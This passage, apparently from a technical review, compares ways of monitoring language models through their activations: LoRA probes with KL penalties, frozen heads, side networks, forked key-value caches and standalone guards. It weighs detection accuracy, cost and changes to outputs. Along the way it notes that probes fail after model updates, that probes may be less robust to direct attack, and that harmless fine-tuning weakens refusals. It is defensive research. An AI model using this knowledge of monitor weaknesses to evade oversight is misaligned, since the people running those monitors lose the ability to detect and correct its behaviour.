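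Ridder and colleagues also measured how much detection performance they lost by keeping the model able to write. With Qwen3-4B, the jointly trained detector had an AUC of 0.9269. When they removed the model's output layer and trained for detection alone, the AUC rose to 0.9311. The strong KL penalty in Llama-3.1-8B lowered AUC by about the same amount, 0.004. The tasks and penalties differ, so the close match is partly coincidence, but both experiments suggest that keeping the language-modelling function reduces detection performance only slightly.

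### Penalties on activations

A penalty can compare activations instead of predictions. *HiddenGuard* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a retention loss of this kind in a system that detects harmful passages and blacks out individual words. The loss uses the squared distance between two sets of activations and is meant to keep the activations for harmless text unchanged. A second loss pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original direction. The weight on the retention loss starts at zero and rises during training until the two losses count equally.

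The retention loss likely affects the tradeoff in two ways. It covers only harmless text, so the adapter can change the model's behaviour on harmful requests, where a developer may not mind. This hardly helps with detecting invented facts, because true and false names often appear in the same sentence. The loss also uses squared distance, which penalises movement equally in all directions, whereas a KL penalty allows large movements in directions that barely affect the next token. For the same damage to the text, a retention loss should therefore allow fewer changes that could help a detector than a KL penalty does.

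The published experiments don't test either effect. Mei and colleagues report at least 99.97% accuracy for the part that recognises harmful text, and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.86 for the word-level part on Llama-3-8B. Their ablations remove or replace these parts but never the retention loss. The equations are also unreliable as printed. The retention equation compares activations for harmless text with the adapter's output for harmful text, which contradicts the explanation beside it.

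It is also unclear whether the adapters share a path with generation. The text describes them as producing a signal without modifying the model, but the training pseudocode adds them to the model's weights. The benchmark scores give some reason for concern, because a monitor on a separate path could lower them only through mistaken redactions. On MMLU-Pro, Llama-3-8B fell from 41.0% to 39.6%, a drop of about 2.2 standard errors for independent runs on 12,000 questions. The other two models fell by 0.2 and 0.7 points, and all three lost 0.1 or 0.2 points on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10.

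Activations can move in ways that matter to a probe but hardly affect the text. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (ICML 2026) starts with models that don't refuse harmful requests and trains them on a signal from a linear harmfulness probe, with a KL penalty to keep them close to the originals. When the probe stayed fixed, training shifted the activations across its decision boundary, but the answers remained largely harmful and another linear probe could still have detected the harmfulness. This was a failure because the aim was to change the answers, but being able to shift activations with little effect on the text is an advantage for a monitor that has to leave the answers alone.

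### Frozen heads with more capacity

Researchers can also improve on a linear probe without an adapter. Liang and Wang trained small neural networks on the frozen Qwen2.5-7B, using the entity labels that Obeso and colleagues had released. Freezing the model leaves its output unchanged, so any improvement in detection accuracy involves no loss of output quality.

| Test set | AUC, linear | AUC, neural network | Recall, linear | Recall, neural network |
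|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.902 | 0.953 | 68.9% | 70.2% |
| LongFact, extended | 0.889 | 0.940 | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| HealthBench | 0.965 | 0.955 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.834 | 0.922 | 17.3% | 68.9% |

Recall is again measured at a 10% false positive rate. On LongFact, the AUC rose by 0.051, about as much as Obeso and colleagues got from an adapter on the same model, but recall rose by only 1.3 points, compared with 12 for the adapter. On HealthBench, the neural network had the lower AUC but the higher recall. The large improvement on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, is mostly due to an unusually weak linear probe.

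These figures need caution. The paper lists an accuracy for every probe that is identical to its AUC to four digits, which is very unlikely for two different quantities. Liang and Wang's linear probe on LongFact also has an AUC 0.064 higher than Obeso and colleagues' linear probe for the same model, a larger gap than either the neural network or the adapter produced. Different scoring may explain this, since Liang and Wang score single tokens and Obeso and colleagues score whole entities. Either way, we can't tell from these two papers whether a frozen neural network matches a LoRA probe without testing both on the same data with the same scoring. If the frozen network came close, there would be little reason to put an adapter in the generating model.

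### The layer the head reads

The best layer seems to depend on whether the layers below can adapt. For frozen models, Liang and Wang used an automatic search that trained a new probe at three random layers and then at five more, each chosen using the earlier results. The search selected layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, well below the 95% depth that Obeso and colleagues chose. For Qwen2.5-7B it selected layer 29. That model has 28 layers, so layer 29 is presumably the output of the last one, with the input counted as the first. The results for the two models are quite different, and eight trials per model are too few to show that either layer is the best.

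When a model has adapters, placing the head later puts more trainable layers beneath it. Ridder and colleagues raised the AUC of their detection-only version of Qwen3-4B from 0.9311 to 0.9368 by moving the head from the middle to the final layer. They kept the head in the middle for the version that also writes text.

No controlled experiment shows how the head's layer affects preservation of the model's output. Obeso and colleagues didn't measure divergence or quality by layer, so their observation about last-layer heads is anecdotal. Their adapters stop below the head, while Ridder and colleagues also adapt the layers above it, which could help preserve the output. Testing this would require training with and without the upper adapters, keeping the head and KL penalty the same.

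### Adapter rank

The effect of rank is even less certain. Liang and Wang's formula includes rank, but their search varied only the layer and used models without adapters. Ridder and colleagues used rank 32 throughout, and Obeso and colleagues varied the penalty but not the rank.

In principle, a higher rank can't worsen the best available compromise, because every rank 8 adapter is also a possible rank 32 adapter. But more trainable parameters make it easier to fit the training examples without learning anything that generalizes. A LoRA probe can then do worse on new text than a linear one, as may have happened in the mathematics result described earlier. To find out what rank does, a developer would have to train adapters of several ranks to the same KL divergence and compare their recall on text outside the training set.

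## Case reports of side effects that averages miss

An adapter can change how a model answers certain questions while barely changing its average scores. Obeso and colleagues published four pairs of answers in which an original Llama model answers confidently, while a version with a monitoring adapter hedges, omits details or takes back what it has just written.

### More caution about facts

In one pair, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for evidence on collagen for knee arthritis. The original model describes three studies and gives a full reference for each. The adapted model also describes studies, listing one twice, but in its reference list it writes that it couldn't find the studies it had mentioned and apologises for the confusion.

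In another pair, a user asks Llama-3.3-70B for a specific treatment plan for a woman with bipolar disorder who became manic three days after giving birth. The original model recommends doses, including 600 to 900 mg of lithium a day, and describes lithium as generally compatible with breastfeeding. Obeso and colleagues consider the dose too low for acute mania and the breastfeeding claim overstated, and they call such errors potentially life-threatening. The adapted model names similar drugs without doses, warns that lithium can pass into breast milk, and suggests the woman may need to go to hospital.

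In the collagen answer, the model expresses doubt only after it has written the citations. In a third pair, the adapted model likewise gives the wrong name for a referee and then adds that it can't confirm the name. This fits how the adapters work, because training makes the activations at invented names more distinctive, and later tokens can attend to them. Obeso and colleagues did not test this explanation, though.

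These examples are anecdotal and come from models with a last-layer head. The published average scores come from adapters with a lower head, so the more cautious models have no published averages.

### Whether more caution is a fault

Extra hedging helps users only if it appears on a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. If an adapter adds a warning to 30 of the wrong answers and 3 of the right ones, 91% of the warnings are deserved. If it instead adds warnings to 45 of the right ones, only 40% are deserved, the same as the overall error rate. Users then learn nothing from the warnings, and good answers look doubtful. The published pairs don't show which pattern an adapter follows, because none of them starts from an original answer that was clearly right.

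Even well-placed caution can make a response less useful. The user in the lithium example asked for a specific plan and got no doses. A win rate scores that response the same way regardless of who is asking, but leaving out doses may be safer for a public chatbot and may make the answer useless to a psychiatrist who can check a dose against a guideline.

Whoever is responsible for the model's answers in a particular product should therefore make this decision. The team that trains the monitor is poorly suited to make it because its goal is a high detection score. If the people responsible want more caution, they can train for it openly and test the result, as Ridder and colleagues did.

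*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes changing a model's behavior by training LoRA adapters on the scores of probes for harmfulness and dishonesty, with a KL penalty that limits changes on harmless requests. The probe stays fixed during each update of the model, so the adapter can reduce the loss only by changing the model's activations. The paper reports a better balance of safety and usefulness than two common alternatives achieve. A LoRA probe with a KL penalty has nearly the same components, so it could plausibly change a model's behavior by accident, especially on text that the penalty doesn't cover.

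### Less caution, and different signals for other detectors

Adapters can also make a model less cautious. Researchers trained three types of adapter (LoRA and two variants, DoRA and PiSSA) to answer factual questions in short phrases, using three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and three question sets. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B gave no real answer to 106 of the 1,805 test questions from one set, NQ-Open. With a LoRA adapter, the number fell to 3. It fell from 98 to 3 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 68 to 5 in Mistral-7B. The average accuracy gain across the experiments, only 1 to 3%, does not reveal that the models had almost stopped answering "I don't know".

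The researchers mainly studied how adapters affect the detection of wrong answers. They tested seven detectors that need no training. Three sample ten answers to the same question and measure how well the answers agree, and the other four use the probabilities the model gives its own tokens. Fine-tuning raised the average AUC of some detectors by as much as 0.14, although it made the models only slightly more accurate. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model's uncertainty is encoded and expressed, and adds little knowledge.

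Much of the improvement seems to come from more uniform answers. On NQ-Open, the standard deviation of Llama's answer length fell from 5.0 tokens to 1.8 with LoRA. Showing the original model short sample answers also shortened its answers on average, but their length varied more than before and the detectors did not improve. The researchers therefore don't claim that the adapted models are better at judging their own uncertainty.

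Adapters made some detectors worse. With LoRA on Mistral-7B and NQ-Open, the AUC of a linear probe fell from 0.775 to 0.728, while that of a detector based on the probability of the answer rose from 0.679 to 0.789. The researchers had trained a new probe on the adapted model, so an outdated probe can't explain the fall. With every model and adapter type, linear probes did worse on NQ-Open and better on TriviaQA.

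None of these adapters was used for a monitor, and the researchers used no KL penalty, but one adapter helped one detector and harmed another on the same questions. This suggests that an adapter added for one monitor may shift the signals that other monitors use, and that developers should retest all the monitors.

### Probes and thresholds that no longer fit

The risk is greater for probes that a developer trained on the original model and keeps using after updating it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested such probes on two models after adding LoRA adapters for instruction following, safety or privacy. Across 720 combinations of model, adapter, monitor, layer and probe training run, the median loss of AUC was only 0.037, but 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05, and 14% ended below 0.70. The 720 results come from six adapters, so other adapters could give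 quite different percentages.

Some monitors degraded far more than others. Across all the updates Duan tested, including rounding the weights, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those that separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that merely sound unsafe. Retraining recovered a median of 98% of the loss in the 42 cases checked, which suggests the information was still in the activations but had moved.

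A monitor can stop working well at its old threshold even if its AUC is stable. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores and the threshold flags 1% of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by one standard deviation, the AUC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed, but the monitor now flags about 9% of harmless prompts.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found shifts of this kind in released model updates. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then swapped in the updated model. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUC moved by more than 0.006. An update of Mistral-7B-Instruct had the opposite effect on one probe, whose recall fell from 74% to 37% although its AUC fell only from 0.978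 to 0.973. These updates changed the models far more than a monitoring adapter would, and the Mistral update also altered the model's configuration, so an adapter may not cause shifts of this size.

A KL penalty may not protect the other monitors, since activations in the middle layers can change with little effect on the model's predictions. Obeso and colleagues' adapters are in every layer below the head, so they could affect almost any other probe on a shared path. No published experiment seems to have measured this effect on other probes.

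Probes that stop working after a model update can be repaired with little effort, but one repair alone may not be enough. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the original and updated models, fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. This repaired all 111 probes that needed it, by a lenient standard that required the map to recover half of the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70. Shire and Kim tried this with two kinds of map on their own LoRA adapters. At the old threshold, the false positive rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine cases with one map and in three of nine with the other. In their tests on released models, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target. A developer should therefore check the probe's ranking and its threshold separately.

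### Refusals and skills

By 2024, researchers had found that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the training data contains nothing malicious. To address this, *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) projects the adapter's weights in selected layers onto a subspace associated with safety. The method derives the subspace from the weights of the safety-trained model and its base version, and needs no further data or training.

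Newer models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that harmfulness rose substantially after LoRA training on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, responses to harmful requests then scored 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.20 and 0.22 for two larger Qwen models. *Skin-Deep* (2026) reports much larger losses in seven models after training on at most a few dozen harmless examples. It used a small set of test prompts, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

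The closest evidence on hallucination monitors comes from *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), which found that LoRA adapters meant to make models more truthful also made them refuse fewer harmful requests. The paper traces this to attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that are involved in both hallucination and refusal. When the researchers altered the activations of 20 of these shared heads in the original model, more harmful requests succeeded.

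Adapters don't always damage a model. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 classes, a task fairly close to a monitor's. When they trained on labels alone, scores on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and IFEval stayed near those of the original model. But they kept only the five runs that beat the original on every task, so the result doesn't describe a typical run. Four of the five used a learning rate of 0.00005, a tenth of the rate in the Dolly experiment. The researchers didn't test refusals.

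The MMLU scores described earlier measure the skills of models with adapters trained only for detection, but no one seems to have published a test of their refusals. Few of the prompts that Obeso and colleagues used to check their adapted models give a model reason to refuse. A KL penalty might not preserve refusals, since it acts on the training text, which in their case consisted of answers to factual questions. A developer could add harmful requests and the original model's refusals to that text, then count refusals before and after training, as in the acceptance test described earlier.

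### From examples to rates

A published example can show that an effect exists. Rounding can make two greedy answers diverge, but it is unlikely to make a model start disowning its citations. Estimating how often the effect occurs also requires knowing how many answers someone read to find the examples. Four cases would be one in ten among 40 answers, but one in 10,000 among 40,000.

To estimate the rate, a developer could draw 1,000 prompts at random from real traffic and collect answers from the model with and without the adapter. People who don't know which version wrote which answer would then mark hedges, retractions and refusals. If the adapter added a hedge to 30 answers, the rate would be about 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 4%. Such a sample would miss an effect that occurs once in 10,000 answers about 90% of the time. To find it, the developer would need prompts chosen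 to provoke it, and the published examples suggest starting with requests for references, drug doses and obscure names.

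## Comparisons of monitors kept on a separate path

Developers can avoid these side effects by keeping the monitor's trained layers out of the computation that produces the text. As proved earlier, the next-token probabilities then stay the same apart from rounding. This requires extra computation, ranging from well under 1% of the model's own to about 100%.

### What a separate pass has to recompute

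Because an adapter changes the keys and values in every layer above it, a separate pass can reuse the original model's results only up to the lowest adapted layer. If a model has L layers and the monitor branches off after layer k, the server has to run this share of the layers again:

(L − k)/L

In a model with 32 layers, a branch after layer 16 adds half a pass of computation, and a branch after layer 30 adds 6.25% of a pass. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that two copied layers in a model of this size added 6.28% to the arithmetic operations and 7% to the running time.

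If a monitor has an adapter in the first layer, its separate pass can't reuse any of the generation pass's computation. The separate pass can still stop at the layer the head reads, but this saves little compute when the head is near the top. Obeso and colleagues' Llama probe has adapters in layers 1 to 30 of 32, so a separate pass for it would take about 94% of the compute of a full pass. Their KL-regularised version avoids this extra compute by sharing a path with generation, but it slightly changes the text.

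A monitor that checks a finished answer can process all its tokens in parallel, so it can add less time than expected from the extra computation. This doesn't apply to a monitor that scores each token as it appears.

The branch also needs its own key-value cache for the layers it runs again. In Llama-3.1-8B, keys and values take 131 KB per token across all layers. For an 8,000-token conversation, a complete second cache would take about 1 GB, and a cache for a two-layer branch about 66 MB. If the monitor also has to score later turns, the server should keep this cache between turns. The original model's cache can't replace it, because it doesn't contain the vectors the branch starts from.

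Using the original keys and values with an adapter can greatly reduce accuracy. *ForkKV* (2026), which studies agents that use several LoRA adapters on one model, reports that full reuse of the cache lowered accuracy by 5.40 points on average. In the worst case, Llama3-8B's score on the APIGen test fell from 39.77 to 17.82. The paper's own method for sharing cached data between adapters lost only 0.71 points on average. These scores measure written answers, not detection, but a monitoring adapter would have the same mismatch between its weights and the cache.

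### Retraining the last layers on a branch

Branching near the top takes little compute, but it works only if a few layers are enough to detect the target. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. They used about 70,000 synthetic training prompts, half of which tried to elicit information about building biological weapons. The branch is a copy of the model's last layers, and training adjusts only the copy. To classify a prompt, the server appends a question about whether the prompt is harmful, and the branch predicts "harmful" or "not" as the next word.

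The harmful test set had about 4,000 dangerous questions, disguised in various ways, and 2,500 prompts that human attackers had used to get a harmful answer from another model. On the log-space AUC described earlier, a branch with one retrained layer did about as well as a standalone classifier that takes roughly 25% as much compute to run as the main model. Any gain from retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was within the variation between training runs.

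The upper layers therefore seem to hold most of the information this task needs. Early tests are consistent with this, since linear probes worked well up to the final layer. The result may not apply to detecting invented facts, where adapters throughout the model clearly outperformed a linear probe. No one seems to have tested a one-layer branch on that task.

Cunningham and colleagues put the one-layer branch's computation at 4.25% of the main model's, and that of a linear probe reading the same suffix at 3%. Most of the branch's computation would then come from running the suffix through the whole model. They call these figures illustrative because the real ones depend on confidential details of the architecture.

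Their cheapest good detector was a linear probe with an exponential moving average. If sₜ is the probe's score at token t, the average is

EMAₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 EMAₜ₋₁

The running average starts at zero, and its highest value is the prompt's score. A single token with a score of 0.9 among zeros raises the average to only 0.45, while three such tokens in a row raise it to 0.79. A short dangerous passage can therefore trigger an alarm in a long prompt, but one odd word usually can't. This probe's performance fell between that of standalone classifiers using 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model, while the probe used an illustrative 0.1%. The linear probe on the suffix did about as well using 3%.

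The attackers who supplied the 2,500 prompts had no access to these detectors and didn't know about them, so none of the detectors faced deliberate attempts to evade them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could be less robust than standalone classifiers under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model being attacked. A branch that shares nearly all its layers with that model may have the same weakness.

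### Switching adapters on for moderation and off for generation

*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) describes an older design that uses one set of model weights for two separate passes. It freezes a chat model and trains rank 32 adapters on the query and key matrices of the attention layers, together with a classification head. The server switches the adapters on to score a conversation and off to write an answer.

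They trained three versions on about 25,000 labelled prompt-response pairs from the BeaverTails dataset. They also trained heads without adapters, which shows directly what the adapters add. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The recall and false positive rates use a fixed threshold of 0.5.

| Chat model | AUPRC, head only | AUPRC, with adapters | Recall, head only | Recall, with adapters | False positives, head only | False positives, with adapters |
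|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.91 | 0.94 | 91% | 85% | 38% | 16% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 91% | 82% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.95 | 91% | 88% | 30% | 15% |

The adapters cut the false positive rate by roughly half or more, but they also lowered recall, so part of the reduction comes from the detector flagging less overall. The AUPRC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, rose by 0.02 to 0.03.

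Detection got much worse on unfamiliar data. On prompts that OpenAI published for testing moderation systems, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 56% of the harmful prompts and flagged 51% of the harmless ones, which is hardly better than guessing. The published precision of 83% doesn't fit these two rates, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. Another detector's scores on the same test imply about 1.6 harmful prompts for each harmless one, which would make the precision about 64%.

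Elesedy and colleagues say that their guard needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than a separate one, which saves memory. The adapters and head for the largest model have about 10 million parameters, or 20 MB at two bytes each, compared with 16 GB for a separate guard with 8 billion. They designed the system for phones, where this saving matters. But the adapters are in the attention layers throughout the model, so the moderation pass has to run the whole model again, which roughly doubles the computation for any text it checks.

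They argue that the chat model can't get worse because switching the adapters off restores it exactly. The argument is sound, but they report no chat-quality scores to confirm it. They also didn't train a version that uses the adapters to generate text, so their experiments don't show how much quality the separate path preserves.

The serving software can also undermine the separation. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) examined three connectors, programs that let servers share cached keys and values, and found that all three leave the adapter out of the label under which they store an entry. A server could therefore write an answer using keys and values computed with the moderation adapters on, which could change the answer even though the generating weights are the original ones. Operators can prevent this by keeping the monitor's cache out of shared storage.

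### Side networks that read every layer

A side network is a small model that runs alongside the main one and receives its activations at every layer, without passing anything back. Krishna and colleagues include one in their Disentangled Safety Adapters, presented at ICLR 2026. It has the same general structure as the main model, but its vectors are one-sixteenth as long. The researchers trained it to imitate the main model's predictions before training it as a detector.

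This is the most useful experiment on separate paths because it compares the side network with three alternatives on the same data. The alternatives are a linear probe, a standalone guard about the size of the side network, and a copy of the whole main model with LoRA adapters. The table shows the AUC on SummEdits, where the detector has to find factual errors in document summaries.

| Main model | Small standalone guard | Linear probe | Side network | LoRA copy |
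|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The side network closed the whole gap between the linear probe and the LoRA copy with the Qwen models, and more than 80% of it with the other two. The small standalone guard did little better than chance, so nearly all of the side network's success on this task came from the main model's activations.

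The differences were much smaller on hate speech, unsafe prompts and unsafe responses. Linear probes had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.98, and side networks between 0.92 and 0.99. The hate speech test had only 452 examples, so a difference of 0.01 there means little. The paper does not report recall at a fixed false positive rate.

The side network added 0.77% to the number of arithmetic operations for a 500-token input. In a separate test on 1,000-token inputs, it added about 5% to the running time, though the researchers hadn't optimised the code for speed. A LoRA copy adds about 100% to both the number of operations and the running time.

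These results are the best evidence that a monitor on a separate path can match a LoRA-adapted model without requiring a second pass. But errors in a summary are in one respect easier to detect than invented facts, because the source document is in the prompt. Testing a side network on Obeso and colleagues' labelled answers would show whether it can also replace their LoRA probe.

### Side networks that change the answers

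The same paper describes adapters for making a model safer, and these do change the text. They add their own logits to those of the original model:

combined logits = λ × original logits + (1 − λ) × adapter logits

Here λ is a mixing weight, unrelated to the regularisation strength. At λ = 1 the original model generates the output alone. In the version that preserved the most quality, a detector first classifies the prompt. The software then sets λ to 1 if the prompt seems safe and uses the adapter otherwise.

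Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, a model without specific safety training. On StrongREJECT, lower scores mean less harmful answers to harmful requests.

| Version | MT-Bench | MMLU | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.07 | 51.2% | 0.58 |
| Ordinary LoRA safety training | 6.37 | 46.0% | 0.04 |
| Two copied layers, used on flagged prompts | 7.07 | 50.2% | 0.11 |
| Side network, used on flagged prompts | 6.89 | 48.7% | 0.04 |

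The original model alone answers any prompt that the detector considers safe. Apart from rounding, the MMLU losses in the last two rows must therefore come from acting on the score when the detector flagged an exam question by mistake. The paper's headline figure of 98% of MT-Bench performance also describes these safety adapters and doesn't apply to a side network that only produces a score.

### Forking the key-value cache

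A separate path can consist of extra tokens instead of extra layers. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, describe a method that they call forking the key-value cache:

1. The model processes the user's prompt and fills the cache.
2. The server appends a fixed suffix of about 30 tokens, which the model processes using the cached keys and values.
3. A linear probe reads the activations at the end of the suffix.
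4. The server deletes the suffix's keys and values, and the model answers from the end of the original prompt.

The prompt's keys and values don't depend on later tokens, so once the server deletes the suffix, nothing left in the cache depends on it.

The method addresses the effect of typos on probes that read only the end of a prompt. In three models, a mistyped letter rotated the activation vector at that token by 43 to 56 degrees on average. The effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. A typo near the end of a prompt can therefore disrupt the probe even if the model processes the request correctly.

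David and colleagues measured the damage with a probe for malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, using 168,440 prompts from 29 datasets. They made about three small changes to each test prompt, such as mistyping the last word or replacing a question mark with a period. All recall figures are at a 1% false positive rate.

| Method | Recall, clean prompts | Recall, with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 97.4% | 85.4% |
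| Same probe, trained on prompts with typos | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Probe at the end of a forked suffix | 99.3% | 98.7% |

The ordinary probe's AUC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925, another case where a small drop in AUC accompanied a serious loss in detection at a low false positive rate. The fork nearly removed that loss in detection.

Another solution is to use a probe that reads the whole prompt. The same typos lowered recall by at most half a point for three such probes, with no suffix. When the researchers mistyped every second word, however, recall fell by 16.8 points for the probe that averages over all tokens and by about 4 points for two that give more weight to the most informative tokens.

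On unfamiliar data the fork still improved detection, but it didn't protect against typos. The researchers trained the probe on all datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On the seven datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts, average recall on clean text was 38.9% without the fork and 47.2% with it. Typos lowered recall by 3.5 points without the fork and 4.5 with it. The recovery in the table therefore applies to prompts like those in the training data, and even with the fork the probe missed more than half of the malicious prompts from new sources.

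The fork's percentage slowdown is smaller for longer prompts, because the suffix adds about 30 tokens regardless of prompt length. When the server handled 32 requests at once, the fork added 71 milliseconds (35%) to the 201 needed for 75-token prompts, and 135 milliseconds (3%) to the 4,152 needed for 1,530-token prompts. With one request at a time, the delay was under 4 milliseconds. The suffix also takes up 3.75 MB of cache per request until the server deletes it.

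These figures are for a single check before the model answers. To monitor the answer as well, the server would have to fork repeatedly during generation. Forking after every 100 generated tokens would add 30 suffix tokens, or 30% more tokens to process.

### Whether forked output is byte-identical

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), an October follow-up, states that the answer a user receives is "byte-identical" to one produced without the suffix. This claim follows from the design, and neither paper reports a test comparing the two outputs.

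In exact arithmetic, the fork would not change the model's answers. On a real server, it may change the rounding, because it affects the size of the matrices that the software multiplies and how the server batches requests. It is safer to claim that the fork doesn't systematically change the answers. An operator can check this with the replay test described earlier for capturing activations.

### What the suffix should ask

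The first study used a generic suffix. David and Fomin then compared different wordings on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, again testing each probe on datasets it was not trained on. Some suffixes were instructions to start the response by naming the input's class, which is another reason to delete the suffix before the model answers.

The table shows the average change in percentage points, relative to a probe without a suffix, over nine sets of malicious prompts. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

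| Suffix | AUC, Llama | AUC, Qwen | AUC, Gemma | Recall, Llama | Recall, Qwen | Recall, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

Measured by AUC, asking for a classification helps about as much with meaningless labels as with real ones. At a 1% false positive rate, naming the real classes clearly improves recall on Llama and Gemma. On Llama, the A/B suffix raised AUC but lowered recall compared with no suffix, so a developer who chose the wording by AUC could end up with a weaker monitor.

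The generic suffix in the first study raised Llama's recall on unfamiliar data by 8 points, whereas the instruction to read carefully lowered it by 9. The studies used different wordings and test sets, and recall at this threshold is noisy, so the effect sizes are uncertain. Developers should test the exact suffix on data from new sources. Even with the best wording, average recall on Llama was only about 51%, up from 31%.

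Adding a suffix usually also helps probes that combine all positions instead of reading a single token. David and Fomin tested four kinds, and the AUC was higher with the suffix than without it in 110 of 120 combinations of model, layer, probe and suffix. The best wording varied from probe to probe.

A developer could also train an adapter for the suffix alone. Activated LoRA (Greenewald et al.) applies its adapter only to tokens after a chosen point, so it can reuse the original model's cache for everything before that point. The adapter would then run on about 30 tokens instead of the whole prompt.

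### A standalone streaming guard

A developer can also leave the main model's activations alone and run a separate guard model. Qwen (2025) released one such guard, Qwen3Guard, in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It is one of the few guards that can check an answer while the main model is still generating it. Its streaming variant has a head that classifies each new token's context as safe, controversial or unsafe. A second variant reads a complete prompt or response and outputs its classification as text.

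The variant that writes verdicts averaged an F1 score of 88.1 in the smallest size and 90.0 in the largest on seven English prompt sets. These averages are somewhat inflated because the guard can treat controversial cases as safe or as unsafe, and the average uses whichever setting scored better on each set. Qwen describes the streaming variant as modestly less accurate.

The guard has to process all the text itself, so the proportion of computation it adds depends on its size relative to the main model. Going by parameter counts, the smallest guard adds about 7.5% to the computation of a model with 8 billion parameters and less than 1% to that of a model with 70 billion. The largest guard adds about 100% and 11%, respectively. On a phone, even a small guard takes up memory needed by a main model of similar size.

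Qwen3Guard's main advantage is its independence from the main model. It reads only text, so it can stay the same when that model is updated, and it works with models whose activations the operator can't access. A probe, branch or side network reads the main model's activations, so developers have to retest it after every update and often retrain it. Some retesting of Qwen3Guard is still sensible, because a new model may write in ways that weren't in the guard's training data.

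A standalone guard can't use what the main model computes but doesn't write. On SummEdits, this left Krishna and colleagues' small standalone guards far behind a side network of similar size. Larger guards may not have this problem, since Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on other models' answers.

### Detection, output change and cost

The table compares the main designs. Detection figures are comparable only between rows with the same letter in the second column, because the other rows use different data or metrics. An asterisk marks an overhead figure that was estimated for illustration or calculated, not measured. "None by design" means that the monitor doesn't change the text, apart from rounding, as long as no one acts on the score, but the researchers didn't report testing this.

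| Design | Group | Detection | Change to the text | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Krishna and colleagues | A | AUC 0.62–0.83 | None by design | Almost none |
| Side network, Krishna and colleagues | A | AUC 0.88–0.90 | None by design | 0.8% of operations, 5% of time |
| LoRA copy of the model, Krishna and colleagues | A | AUC 0.88–0.93 | None by design | About 100%* |
| Moving-average probe, Cunningham and colleagues | B | Between classifiers costing 2% and 9% | None by design | 0.1%* |
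| One retrained layer on a branch, Cunningham and colleagues | B | Close to a classifier costing 25% | None by design | 4.25%* |
| LoRA probe with KL penalty on a shared path, Obeso and colleagues | C | AUC 0.890 | 0.0046 nats per token, no clear loss of quality | Almost none* |
| LoRA probe on a separate path, Obeso and colleagues | C | AUC 0.894 | None by design | About 94%* |
| Adapters switched on and off, Elesedy and colleagues | D | Recall 88% at 15% false positives | None by design | About 100%* |
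| Forked cache, David and colleagues | E | Recall 99% at 1% false positives, or 47% on unfamiliar data | None by design | 3–35% of prompt processing time with 32 requests at once |
| Standalone guard, Qwen | F | F1 88–90 on prompts | None by design | 7.5–100% of a model with 8 billion parameters* |

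## Reports from deployed systems and the cost of acting on a score

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published accounts of probes they built for live services. These probes read activations without changing them, so what users lose depends almost entirely on what the system does when a score is high.

### Refusals and compute at Anthropic

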